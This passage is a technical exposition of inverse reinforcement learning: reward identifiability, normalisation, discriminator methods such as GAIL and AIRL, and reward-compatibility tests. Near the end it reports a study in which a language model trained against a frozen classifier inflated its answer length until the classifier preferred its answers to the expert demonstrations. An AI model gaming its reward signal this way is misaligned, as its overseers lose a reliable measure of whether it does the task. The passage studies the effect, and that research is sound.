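The two objectives treat the expert's lucky arrival in y differently. If y were much better than x, a softmax agent would probably have taken the certain route to y, so under the likelihood, the expert's gamble is evidence against a large difference. The min-max loss simply credits the expert with the reward it received. The likelihood accounts for the gamble the expert faced, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to need less data when some reward in the class fits the expert. But with random transitions, a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be the best one,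 and they leave open whether any practical algorithm can have both advantages. When the reward is a neural network, neither loss is generally convex in the network's weights.

### Other regularisers

Shannon entropy is not the only bonus that gives an agent a unique optimal policy. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the log-policy reward to any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities. With Ω′(a) as the derivative of the penalty with respect to the probability of a, their reward is

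r(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ π(a′|s)Ω′(a′) + Ω(π(·|s)),

where π is the expert's policy and the derivatives are taken there. Under this reward, an agent's objective equals minus its expected discounted divergence from the expert's policy, so imitating the expert exactly is the unique optimum. The divergence is the one that belongs to Ω. For negative Shannon entropy it is the KL divergence, and the formula reduces to log π.

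One version of Tsallis entropy gives a bonus of ½(1 − Σ π(a|s)²), and half the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities replaces the KL divergence. In A, the random expert's reward is then −0.04 for moving and −0.64 for staying. In B, it is −0.01 for staying and −0.81 for moving. Unlike Shannon entropy, this bonus allows an optimal policy to give some actions zero probability, so the deterministic expert also has a bounded reward, which is 0 for the expert's action and −1 for the other. The ordinary inverse Bellman operator returns the same reward for a classifier with scores of 0 and −1.

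## Choosing one reward among those that fit the behaviour

The log-policy reward reproduces a softmax expert exactly, but so do infinitely many other rewards. The choice among them doesn't affect how policies compare in the world where the expert acted, but it can greatly affect predictions of how the expert would act after the transitions change. Such predictions are one of the main reasons for inferring a reward. Lucas raised this problem in economics in 1976, arguing that a model fitted to old decisions predicts new ones poorly because people change their decision rules when their circumstances change.

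### How far a softmax policy determines the reward

Suppose the learner knows the transitions and the discount factor, and the policy π gives every action a positive probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that π is soft-optimal for a reward r exactly when some function c of the state satisfies

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)].

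The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so any two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice.

For the proof, first suppose that π is soft-optimal for r, and let c(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,·) be the soft value of s. The softmax rule gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s), and the soft Bellman equation gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[c(s′)]. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the formula. For the converse, take any bounded c, define r by the formula, and let Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so log Σ exp Q(s,·) = c(s). Hence Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[c(s′)], which is the soft Bellman equation for r. That equation has only one bounded solution, so Q is the soft Q-function of r, and its softmax is π.

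The function c is therefore the soft value function, and the policy does not constrain it. Cao and colleagues also reach this conclusion by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states.

In the two-state world, the policy fixes two of the reward's four degrees of freedom. Adding a constant to c adds a constant to the reward, which affects no decision, so the only other quantity that matters is d = c(B) − c(A), the extra value of being in B. In A, the reward for moving exceeds the reward for staying by log 4 − d/2. In B, the reward for staying exceeds the reward for moving by log 9 − d/2. If d is large, the expert moves in A to reach B, whereas if d is zero, it moves because moving itself has the higher reward.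 Both explanations predict the same choices as long as moving in A leads to B.

The theorem depends on how the expert randomises. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends its results to agents with other strongly convex penalties in place of entropy, but not to greedy experts or to epsilon-greedy ones, which take the best action except for an occasional random choice. Such policies show which action is best but not by how much. The same problem can arise with a penalty that permits zero probabilities. For example, under the squared-probability version of Tsallis entropy, the deterministic expert is optimal when its own action has a reward of 0 and the other has −1, and also when the other has −5.

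### Fixing the average reward in each state

To select one reward, the learner needs one more condition per state. A statewise normalisation supplies it by fixing an average of the rewards there:

Σ m(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the sum runs over the actions, m(a|s) is a reference distribution and g(s) is a given number. The designer chooses both, and three choices are common.

The oldest method puts all of m's weight on one reference action, or anchor, whose reward the designer already knows. This is often doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Rust's model of when to replace bus engines uses this kind of normalisation. The anchor can differ from state to state.

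If no action has a known reward, m can be uniform and g can be zero, which makes the rewards in each state average zero. This choice is convenient, but it means assuming that no state is better than another for an agent that picks its actions at random.

The third choice takes the average from other data. Suppose one set of hospital records contains doctors' treatment decisions without the outcomes, and another contains outcomes without the treatments. If the doctors follow the same policy in both and the outcome measures their reward, the average outcome for each type of patient is the average reward under the expert's own policy. The designer can then set m to π and g to that average. However, behaviour determines only the ratio of the reward to the entropy weight, so outcomes in other units must first be divided by that weight, which cannot be inferred from the choices alone.

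A designer may know a policy's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. If policy m has value h(s), the designer can impose that value by setting the policy's expected immediate reward to g(s) = h(s) − γ E[h(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows s after an action drawn from m.

### Solving one linear equation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that each such normalisation selects exactly one reward, and gives a formula for it. Let Q be the bounded solution of

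Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ m(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)].

The normalised reward is then

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ m(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s).

This Q is the ordinary Q-function of an imaginary agent, not of the expert. The agent receives reward log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step and always acts according to m. Since m is fixed, the equation contains no maximum or log of a sum, so it is linear. Solving it requires only evaluating m, not searching for the best policy.

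To check the formula, write W(s) for the average of Q(s,·) under m. Substituting the equation for Q into the formula for r gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − W(s) + γ E[W(s′)].

This is the log-policy reward shaped with c = −W, so π is soft-optimal for it. Its average under m is W(s) − W(s) + g(s) = g(s), as required. To prove uniqueness, suppose two shaping functions both satisfy the normalisation, and let e be their difference. Averaging over m then gives e(s) = γ E[e(s′)] in every state. The largest absolute value of e is therefore at most γ times itself, so e must be zero.

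For the random expert with "stay" fixed at zero reward, m always stays and g = 0. Then W(A) = log 0.2 + 0.5 W(A), so W(A) = −3.22. Similarly, W(B) = log 0.9 + 0.5 W(B), so W(B) = −0.21. The Q-value of moving in A is log 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.21) = −0.33, and subtracting W(A) gives a reward of 2.89. The Q-value of moving in B is log 0.1 + 0.5 × (−3.22) = −3.91, and subtracting W(B) gives a reward of −3.70.

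### One classification and several regressions

With data in place of exact probabilities, the theorem becomes an algorithm called GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward):

1. Train a probabilistic classifier on the expert's state-action pairs and take the log of its probabilities, log π̂(a|s).
2. Start with Q = 0. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), compute the target log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ m(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′).
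3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from s and a, and make it the new Q. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Subtract the average of Q under m in each state and add g(s).

With exact regressions, the estimated reward for moving in A is 1.39 after one round, 2.14 after two and 2.51 after three. The distance to 2.89 halves each round because γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.99 it would shrink by only about 1 percent per round.

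Like CSI, GenPQR starts with an ordinary classifier and uses the transitions afterwards. CSI uses them to convert the classifier's scores into the reward they imply. GenPQR's scores are log-probabilities, which are already a reward, so it needs the transitions only to convert that reward into the one that satisfies the normalisation. For the same reason, it can take the policy from any other maximum-entropy IRL method and compute its reward under a new normalisation without repeating the original training. Very small estimated probabilities have large negative logs, so practitioners may need to clip them.

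GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, which Geng, Nassif and colleagues introduced in 2020 for a fixed anchor action. DeepPQR also estimates the policy first. It then learns the anchor's soft Q-value by regression, using only the transitions in which the expert took that action. It derives the remaining Q-values from the log-odds between the anchor and every other action, then uses another regression to subtract the discounted value of the next state and obtain the reward. GenPQR skips this last regression and can learn from all transitions, whichever action the expert took.

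The difference matters when the anchor is rare. In the long run, the random expert spends a ninth of its time in A and stays there one time in five, so "stay" in A accounts for about 2 percent of its transitions. GenPQR also has to estimate Q for that pair, but its regression can use data from other actions if they have similar effects. The designer can reduce the problem further by choosing an m that favours actions the expert often takes, though a normalisation that is easy to estimate may still be false.

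### When the choice matters

The table gives four rewards for the random expert. The fourth assumes that other records show the expert's own policy earning an average reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The last column gives the probability of moving in A that each reward predicts if both actions always led to A.

| Reward | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Moves in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
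| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.80 |
| "Stay" fixed at zero | 2.89 | 0 | 0 | −3.70 | 0.95 |
| Average of zero in each state | 0.62 | −0.62 | 1.03 | −1.03 | 0.78 |
| Average known from other data | 0.19 | −0.76 | 1.18 | −0.59 | 0.72 |

All four rewards have the random expert's policy as their soft optimum in the original world. They also give the same differences in value between policies there. For example, an agent gains 2.89 by moving from A to B and staying there instead of staying in A forever. With "stay" fixed at zero, the whole difference comes from the first move. With zero averages, moving to B and staying there earns 0.62 + 1.03 = 1.65, and staying in A earns −1.24.

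An analyst who only wants such comparisons can leave the reward unnormalised. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the log-policy as a stand-in for the reward and derives confidence intervals for differences in policy value. Predicting how an expert will act after losing some of its options also requires no normalisation, provided the remaining actions lead where they did before, because shaping still shifts all the Q-values in a state equally. For the same reason, a new starting state doesn't require normalisation either.

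Rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions when the transitions change. If both actions lead to A, the future is the same after either, and only the difference in immediate reward affects the choice. In A this difference is log 4 − d/2, which can be any number because d can be. So for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward that perfectly fits the original behaviour gives a chosen action that probability in A.

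Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no policy. This is right for fitting the behaviour, but for predictions under new transitions the anchor is a factual claim that can be wrong. If the true reward for staying is −1 in A and 0 in B, the correct prediction in the table's changed world is 0.87, not 0.95. An error that is the same in every state would not affect the predictions, because it only adds a constant to the reward.

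Observing the expert in a second environment can replace the assumption with evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward identify it up to a constant if the environments' transitions or discount factors differ enough. Suppose that in a second version of the two-state world, where both actions lead to A, the expert moves in A with probability 0.9. Then log 4 − d/2 = log 9, so d = −1.62, and the reward follows up to a constant. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be badly conditioned when the environments are too similar, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

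A known deadline can serve the same purpose. If the expert makes two decisions and then stops, with no terminal reward, the last decision depends only on immediate rewards, while the first also depends on the value of the state it leads to. Comparing the two decisions shows how much of an action's value comes from future rewards.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a reward can generalise to new transition laws only if the learner has identified it up to a constant. Even this may not be enough if the reward depends on where an action leads. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) considers such rewards, written r(s,a,s′). Shaping is then not the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same. One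 can also redistribute reward among the possible next states, as long as its expected value for each action stays the same, and can assign any reward to a transition that never happens. In the original world, moving in A never leads back to A. A reward for that transition would not affect the data, but it would affect every such move once both actions led to A. All the normalisations above assume that no such reward exists.

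### Experts that do not fit the model

The log-policy reward fits any policy with positive probabilities, and normalising it does not make the fit better evidence of a goal. If the random expert were a machine that chose its actions with fixed probabilities, GenPQR would still return 2.89 and −3.70. A normalised reward has exactly as many free parameters as the policy, so the data cannot be used to test the model.

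Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes about the expert are harmless. They assume a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model of how the expert's policy depends on its reward, and they require the learned reward to rank all policies as the true one does. The maximum-entropy model meets this requirement only if the mistake is in the weight on entropy, because a wrong weight just rescales the reward. The same requirement is equally strict for the model in which the expert applies a softmax to ordinary optimal Q-values. However, if the learned reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one, that softmax model tolerates any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no mistakes.

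Assuming the wrong discount factor is one of the harmful mistakes, and an easy one to make. Suppose the random expert has γ = 0.5, and the analyst knows that the rewards for staying and moving average 0 in A and 5 in B but assumes γ = 0.9. The normalised reward is then 1.69 for staying in A and −1.69 for moving, and 3.72 for staying in B and 6.28 for moving. With γ = 0.9, the softmax policy for this reward is exactly the random expert's, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the fit. With γ = 0.5, the best policy for this reward stays in A and leaves B, the reverse of the expert's usual choices. For people, there may be no correct constant γ. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically, so that their impatience depends on how far away a reward is.

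The problem can remain even if only approximate agreement is required. Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but left the case open. In the later article, they find that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transitions can produce very large errors in the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards in a way that bounds, from above and below, the worst loss from optimising one in place of the other. They do not show that such large errors are typical. In the example just given, the expert's usual choices remain optimal under the learned reward for any assumed discount factor from 0.5 up to about 0.77.

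Prior knowledge about the reward can also help. For instance, if only a single transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, and Skalse and Abate note that their negative result about discounting does not apply in that case. For imitation in an unchanged environment, the learned reward only has to lead to the right behaviour, even if it does not match the expert's intentions. A perfect fit ensures this as long as the learner plans with the same softmax model, transitions and discount factor.

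Observing the expert in a second environment makes the model testable, because two environments supply four action probabilities in the two-state world, while the reward has only three numbers that matter. If the expert moves in A with probability 0.9 when both actions lead to A, then d = −1.62, and the model predicts that the expert will stay in B with probability 0.95. A clearly different figure would count against the model. The lottery machine would pass every such test, because its action probabilities don't depend on the transitions, and neither do those of a softmax agent with the log-policy reward, for which d = 0. If both actions led to A, the machine's unchanged choices would rule out every other value of d, leaving a reward under which neither state is better than the other.

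## Classifiers that tell the expert from the learner

SCIRL, CSI and GenPQR all train a classifier to predict the expert's action. A discriminator instead receives a state-action pair or a whole trajectory and predicts whether the expert or the learner produced it. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to tell the learner's latest samples from the expert's and changing the learner's policy so that its samples look more like the expert's. The learner needs no model of the transitions, but it must act in the environment, often for millions of steps.

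### The optimal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator sees equally many samples from each source. Let p_E(x) and p_L(x) be the probabilities with which the expert and the learner produce the sample x, and let D(x) be the discriminator's probability that x came from the expert. Up to a constant factor, the expected log-loss is

−Σ [p_E(x) log D(x) + p_L(x) log(1 − D(x))].

A flexible discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each x. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_E/D = p_L/(1 − D), so the optimum is

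D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_L(x)).

The log-odds, log[D/(1 − D)], are then log[p_E(x)/p_L(x)], the log of a density ratio.

In the two-state world, the random expert moves in A with probability 0.8. Suppose the learner moves there with probability 0.5. If the discriminator compares only samples from A, it gives "move" a D of 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and log-odds of 0.47. For "stay", the log-odds are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A learner that receives the log-odds as its reward will therefore move more often. Once it also moves with probability 0.8, both log-odds are 0.

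Over all state-action pairs, the ratio also depends on how often each agent visits the state. The table uses long-run frequencies to compare the random expert with a learner that picks each action with equal probability in both states.

| | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of steps | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.800 | 0.089 |
| Learner's share of steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
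| D | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Log-odds | −1.03 | −2.42 | 1.16 | −1.03 |

Even the expert's usual action in A has negative log-odds, because the expert is rarely in A. An action classifier would not show this, since it only compares actions within a state.

A trained network only approximates these numbers. *PDM* (2026), a method for training legged robots, uses a discriminator's log-odds as the reward, so the reward's accuracy depends on how close the discriminator is to optimal.

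### Generative adversarial imitation learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces artificial data such as images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the generator with a policy. Each round of its algorithm, GAIL, runs the current policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator D, and then improves the policy using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward. GAIL limits how far each step can change the policy, which keeps noisy gradients from ruining it.

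The theory behind GAIL uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. No two policies have the same occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon consider maximum-entropy IRL over all possible rewards, with a convex penalty on the reward. They prove that solving the MDP for the recovered reward yields a policy that trades off entropy against the distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's. The penalty determines how that distance is measured, and with no penalty the two occupancy measures match exactly. Allowing only linear rewards gives the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with an entropy bonus added.

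Under GAIL's penalty, the distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures equals, up to a constant, the negative of the lowest log-loss any discriminator can achieve. This distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two measures are the same. The construction works for every strictly decreasing convex loss, so choosing the discriminator's loss amounts to choosing a penalty on rewards. It does not cover the hinge loss, which is flat once the margin exceeds 1.

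Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid that learns to run, they used 80 expert trajectories of about 50 steps each. GAIL scored 10,201, compared with 1,397 for behaviour cloning and 9,575 for the expert. However, GAIL needed 75 million steps of practice, while cloning needed none. Cloning did better on Reacher, an arm-control task, scoring −11 to GAIL's −67 with four expert trajectories.

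The discriminator guides the learner only while the learner and the expert differ. Once their occupancy measures match, D is 0.5 everywhere and GAIL's reward is log 2 for every state-action pair. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so the basic defect of IRL returns. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) therefore calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. With an entropy bonus, the learner stops short of an exact match and the reward still varies slightly, but Ho and Ermon used no bonus on eight of their nine tasks.

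Saving the discriminator from an earlier round does not solve the problem. Rawat and Rust point out that occupancy measures depend on the transitions, so a reward computed from their ratio does too. Suppose that in the rewired two-state world, where "move" leaves the state unchanged, an agent optimises the log-odds in the table. Choosing "move" in A forever gives a total of −2.07, while going to B gives at most −2.36. The agent therefore remains in A, even though the table's only positive entry is for B.

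### A classifier that need not be the expert's reward

A discriminator can also mislead a learner that never manages to match the expert. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano analyses the support-vector version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in these terms. Each new policy is trained so that the latest classifier labels it as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it need not be the expert's actual reward. Christiano finds both names reasonable but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

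His example is a video game in which the human expert sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to collect it. The classifier may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on this rule chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

The density ratio explains the failure. Suppose that at one point in the game the expert makes a detour for the star 5 percent of the time and the learner 0.1 percent. The log-odds are log 50 ≈ 3.91 for the detour and −0.05 for the ordinary route, although the expert takes the ordinary route 19 times out of 20. The log-odds are high for anything the learner does much less often than the expert, whether or not it matters to the expert. The bonus for stars would fall to zero if the learner could match the expert's behavior, but here the learner never does.

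Christiano proposes that the expert inspect the classifier and adapt. In the example, the human would stop collecting stars, and the next classifier would have to use some other difference between the human and the learner. He also describes the two sides as playing a zero-sum game, which explains why Abbeel and Ng train against all earlier policies. If the classifier responded only to the latest policy, the learner could cycle through the same policies.

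### Separating the reward from the learner

The log-odds mix the expert's probabilities with the learner's. If a program can compute the probability q(ξ) of each of the learner's trajectories ξ, it can separate them. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, build q into the discriminator:

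D(ξ) = (exp R(ξ)/Z) / (exp R(ξ)/Z + q(ξ)),

where R(ξ) is the total learned reward of the trajectory and Z is a learned constant. The log-odds are R(ξ) − log Z − log q(ξ), so this is a logistic classifier with a known offset, −log q(ξ). At the optimum exp R(ξ)/Z equals p_E(ξ), whatever the learner does. In the star example, R(ξ) − log Z would be −3.00 for the detour and −0.05 for the ordinary route, which reverses the order of the log-odds. When learner and expert match, the log-odds still fall to zero, but R keeps its values.

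The expression exp R(ξ)/Z is the trajectory-level maximum-entropy model, and Finn and colleagues show that training this discriminator and its learner amounts to fitting that model. The proof has three steps:

1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is an estimate of the model's normalising constant, the sum of exp R over all trajectories. The estimate comes from importance sampling, which weights each sampled trajectory by the inverse of its estimated probability.
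2. With this Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward weights equals the gradient of the model's log-loss on the expert's trajectories, provided the sampling weights stay fixed while differentiating.
3. The learner minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own trajectories. This equals log Z minus its expected reward and minus its entropy, so the learner is solving the usual planning problem with an entropy bonus.

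When transitions are random, their probabilities multiply both terms in the denominator of D and cancel. The binary classifier thus replaces the sum over all trajectories, which is intractable in continuous spaces. GAIL does not use q, so the reward stays mixed into the discriminator. Finn and colleagues note that users discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

### Adversarial IRL

Finn and colleagues reported no experiments. When Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory discriminator, it failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks, because a classifier of whole trajectories overfits easily. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies single steps with

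D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a trainable function. The log-odds, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), serve as the learner's reward, so the learner maximises the sum of f plus an entropy bonus. To keep f from fitting only the latest policy, Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, which requires f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. For moving in A, f is log 0.8 = −0.22. Against a learner that moves half the time, this f gives log-odds of −0.22 + 0.69 = 0.47, as before. Against a learner that moves with probability 0.8, the log-odds are 0, but f is still −0.22. AIRL therefore still has a reward at convergence, but this is the log-policy reward, which fails when the transitions change.

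To obtain a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two trainable parts,

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward, and h absorbs the potential-based shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the expert's soft value function up to a constant, under these conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state, and so does g;
- transitions are deterministic;
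- all states are linked, where two states count as linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them;
- training reaches the optimal f.

For the proof, let V be the expert's soft value function. Under the first two conditions, log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

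The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h has the same value at every state that can follow s. The links extend this equality to all states, so V − h is constant, and so is g − r.

The two-state world satisfies the linking condition, because A can lead to A or B. The softmax agent for a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A chooses the action leading to B with probability 0.62 in either state. Its f is −0.47 for a step into B and −0.97 for a step into A. The gap of 0.5 must equal γ[h(B) − h(A)], so h(B) − h(A) = 1. Since f is the same for a step into B from either state, g(B) − g(A) is also 1, which is the correct difference in reward. The random expert does not fit this form, because no reward that depends only on the state can explain its behaviour. Its choices in A would require h(B) − h(A) = 2.77, while its choices in B would require 4.39.

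With random transitions, the split usually cannot represent the optimal f. The probability π_E(a|s) does not depend on which next state follows, but γh(s′) does, unless h is equal at all possible next states. If every action can lead to every state, h must be constant, and then f cannot distinguish between actions. Letting g depend on the action solves this problem but brings back the ambiguity, because g can then absorb any shaping term.

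*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the global optimum, and that many environments violate the conditions on transitions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes environments that satisfy the linking condition but in which AIRL still cannot recover a transferable reward. It proposes testing instead whether the transition matrix minus the identity has rank one less than the number of states.

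Fu and colleagues' experiments support restricting g to states when the true reward depends only on the state. On random MDPs with 16 states and a reward only in state 0, AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward. When g also depended on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and policies trained on it under new transitions did barely better than random. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing GAIL's policy. When nothing changed between learning and testing, however, the restriction made imitation worse. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL with an unrestricted reward imitated the expert about as well as GAIL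 (1,840 against 1,643), but it scored only 892 with a state-only reward.

Observing the expert in several environments can also yield a transferable reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose these environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

### Training the discriminator to be the policy

AIRL still needs reinforcement learning to turn f into a policy. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, remove this step by putting a trainable policy π̃ where AIRL has exp f. For a whole trajectory, their discriminator is

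D(ξ) = Π π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / (Π π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + Π π(aₜ|sₜ)),

where π is the policy that produced the learner's samples. The transition probabilities cancel again. At the optimum, π̃ assigns the same probability to every sequence of choices as the expert does. In the example of a single choice in A, D can reach 0.615 for "move" only if π̃ moves with probability 0.8. After each round of classification, the learner simply adopts π̃ and collects new trajectories.

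With unlimited data and perfect training, one round would be enough, and behaviour cloning would give the same policy. In practice, training in each round stops early, and the new trajectories expose the classifier to states that the learner reaches by mistake. Barde and colleagues argue that this avoids the compounding errors of cloning. For long episodes, they treat short windows as trajectories. A one-step window assumes that the learner and expert visit states equally often, which is false until the learner has succeeded in imitating the expert, but this version still worked well.

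Their methods matched or beat the earlier ones on all but one environment, and training was more stable than with GAIL or AIRL. They also compared their methods with SQIL, which has no discriminator and uses the label as the reward, 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the learner's. As SQIL's learner improves, more expert-like transitions receive a reward of 0, which can destabilise training. On a task from the bomb-laying game Pommerman, all three variants of the new method beat the baselines, but so did behaviour cloning. Because log π̃ is a log-policy reward, the method does not provide a transferable reward, which Barde and colleagues leave to future work.

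### Results from 2026

*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with ordinary classification by making the learner's loss a weighted sum of AIRL's loss and the log-loss on the expert's actions. Because this quickly makes the learner resemble the expert, the method adds noise to the learner's actions so that the discriminator still receives examples of poor behaviour. The method can also fit f to the true rewards where these are available, but the poker experiment did not do this.

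The experts in that experiment were online players of two-player limit Texas hold'em. The data contain over a million state-action pairs but no folds, because players who fold never reveal their cards. Silue and colleagues used the learned reward to train a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, and played it against one trained on actual winnings. Over 1,000,000 tournaments with 20 random seeds, the agent with Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 14. The agent with AIRL's reward lost 693, with a standard error of 34. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, though the opponent was only a software library's default agent.

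On the mountain-car problem, a weight of about 0.1 on the log-loss helped considerably. A weight of 1 removed the adversarial game, and the discriminator no longer learned a useful reward. Hybrid-AIRL uses the unrestricted f(s,a), so Silue and colleagues do not claim that the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows what happens when a learner optimises the score from a classifier that has stopped learning. The learner was a language model with 3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstration answers written by GPT-5.1, a larger model. A logistic classifier separated the demonstrations from the learner's answers using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The reward was log D, where D is the classifier's output. At first the classifier scored longer answers higher.

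When Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier, the learner's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the learner's answers as more expert than the demonstrations, scoring a random demonstration above a random answer only 7.6 percent of the time. When they kept retraining the classifier on recent answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the classifier scored the demonstration higher about 54 percent of the time, close to chance. Another language model compared the learner's answers with those of the original model, before any fine-tuning. The learner won 85.8 percent of decided comparisons with retraining and 58.1 percent with the frozen classifier, compared with 79.0 percent for fine-tuning alone. When the classifier's features did not include length, freezing made little difference (83.7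 percent, against 84.6 with retraining).

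## Classifying rewards instead of actions

A discriminator classifies samples of behaviour and yields a reward as a by-product. A program can also take a candidate reward as input and decide whether it fits the expert's recorded behaviour. Since many candidates can pass, there is no need to choose one in advance, as normalisation does.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. Let J_E(r) be the expert's expected total reward from the start under reward r, and let J*(r) be the highest expected total any policy can achieve. A reward is in the feasible set if J_E(r) = J*(r), so membership is a yes-or-no label. For the deterministic expert in the two-state world, with rewards that depend only on the state, this equality reduces to Ng and Russell's condition R(B) ≥ R(A).

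For a small MDP with known transitions, linear programming can check membership. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the fact that r is feasible exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every s and a, and E[v(s₀)] = J_E(r),

where s₀ is the starting state. Any v that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as the optimal value in every state. If its average at the start equals the expert's total, no policy can beat the expert. J_E(r) is linear in r, because it adds up the rewards weighted by how often the expert collects them. A finite list of linear constraints therefore describes the whole set.

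### A graded test

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, object that this test treats all the rewards it rejects as equally wrong. In their example, an expert chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a soup, and eats the muffin. Here are three candidate rewards:

| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
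| r₃ | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of them is in the feasible set, since something beats the muffin in each. But r₁ makes the muffin almost the best choice, while r₂ makes it worthless. Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal if r is its reward. The smaller C(r) is, the more compatible r is with the expert, and the feasible set consists of the rewards with C(r) = 0. Their classifier outputs "true" if C(r) is at most a threshold Δ. With Δ = 0.1 it accepts r₁ and r₃ and rejects r₂. It may seem odd that r₁ and r₃ do equally well when they disagree completely about cake and soup, but someone who eats the muffin reveals nothing about how the other two compare.

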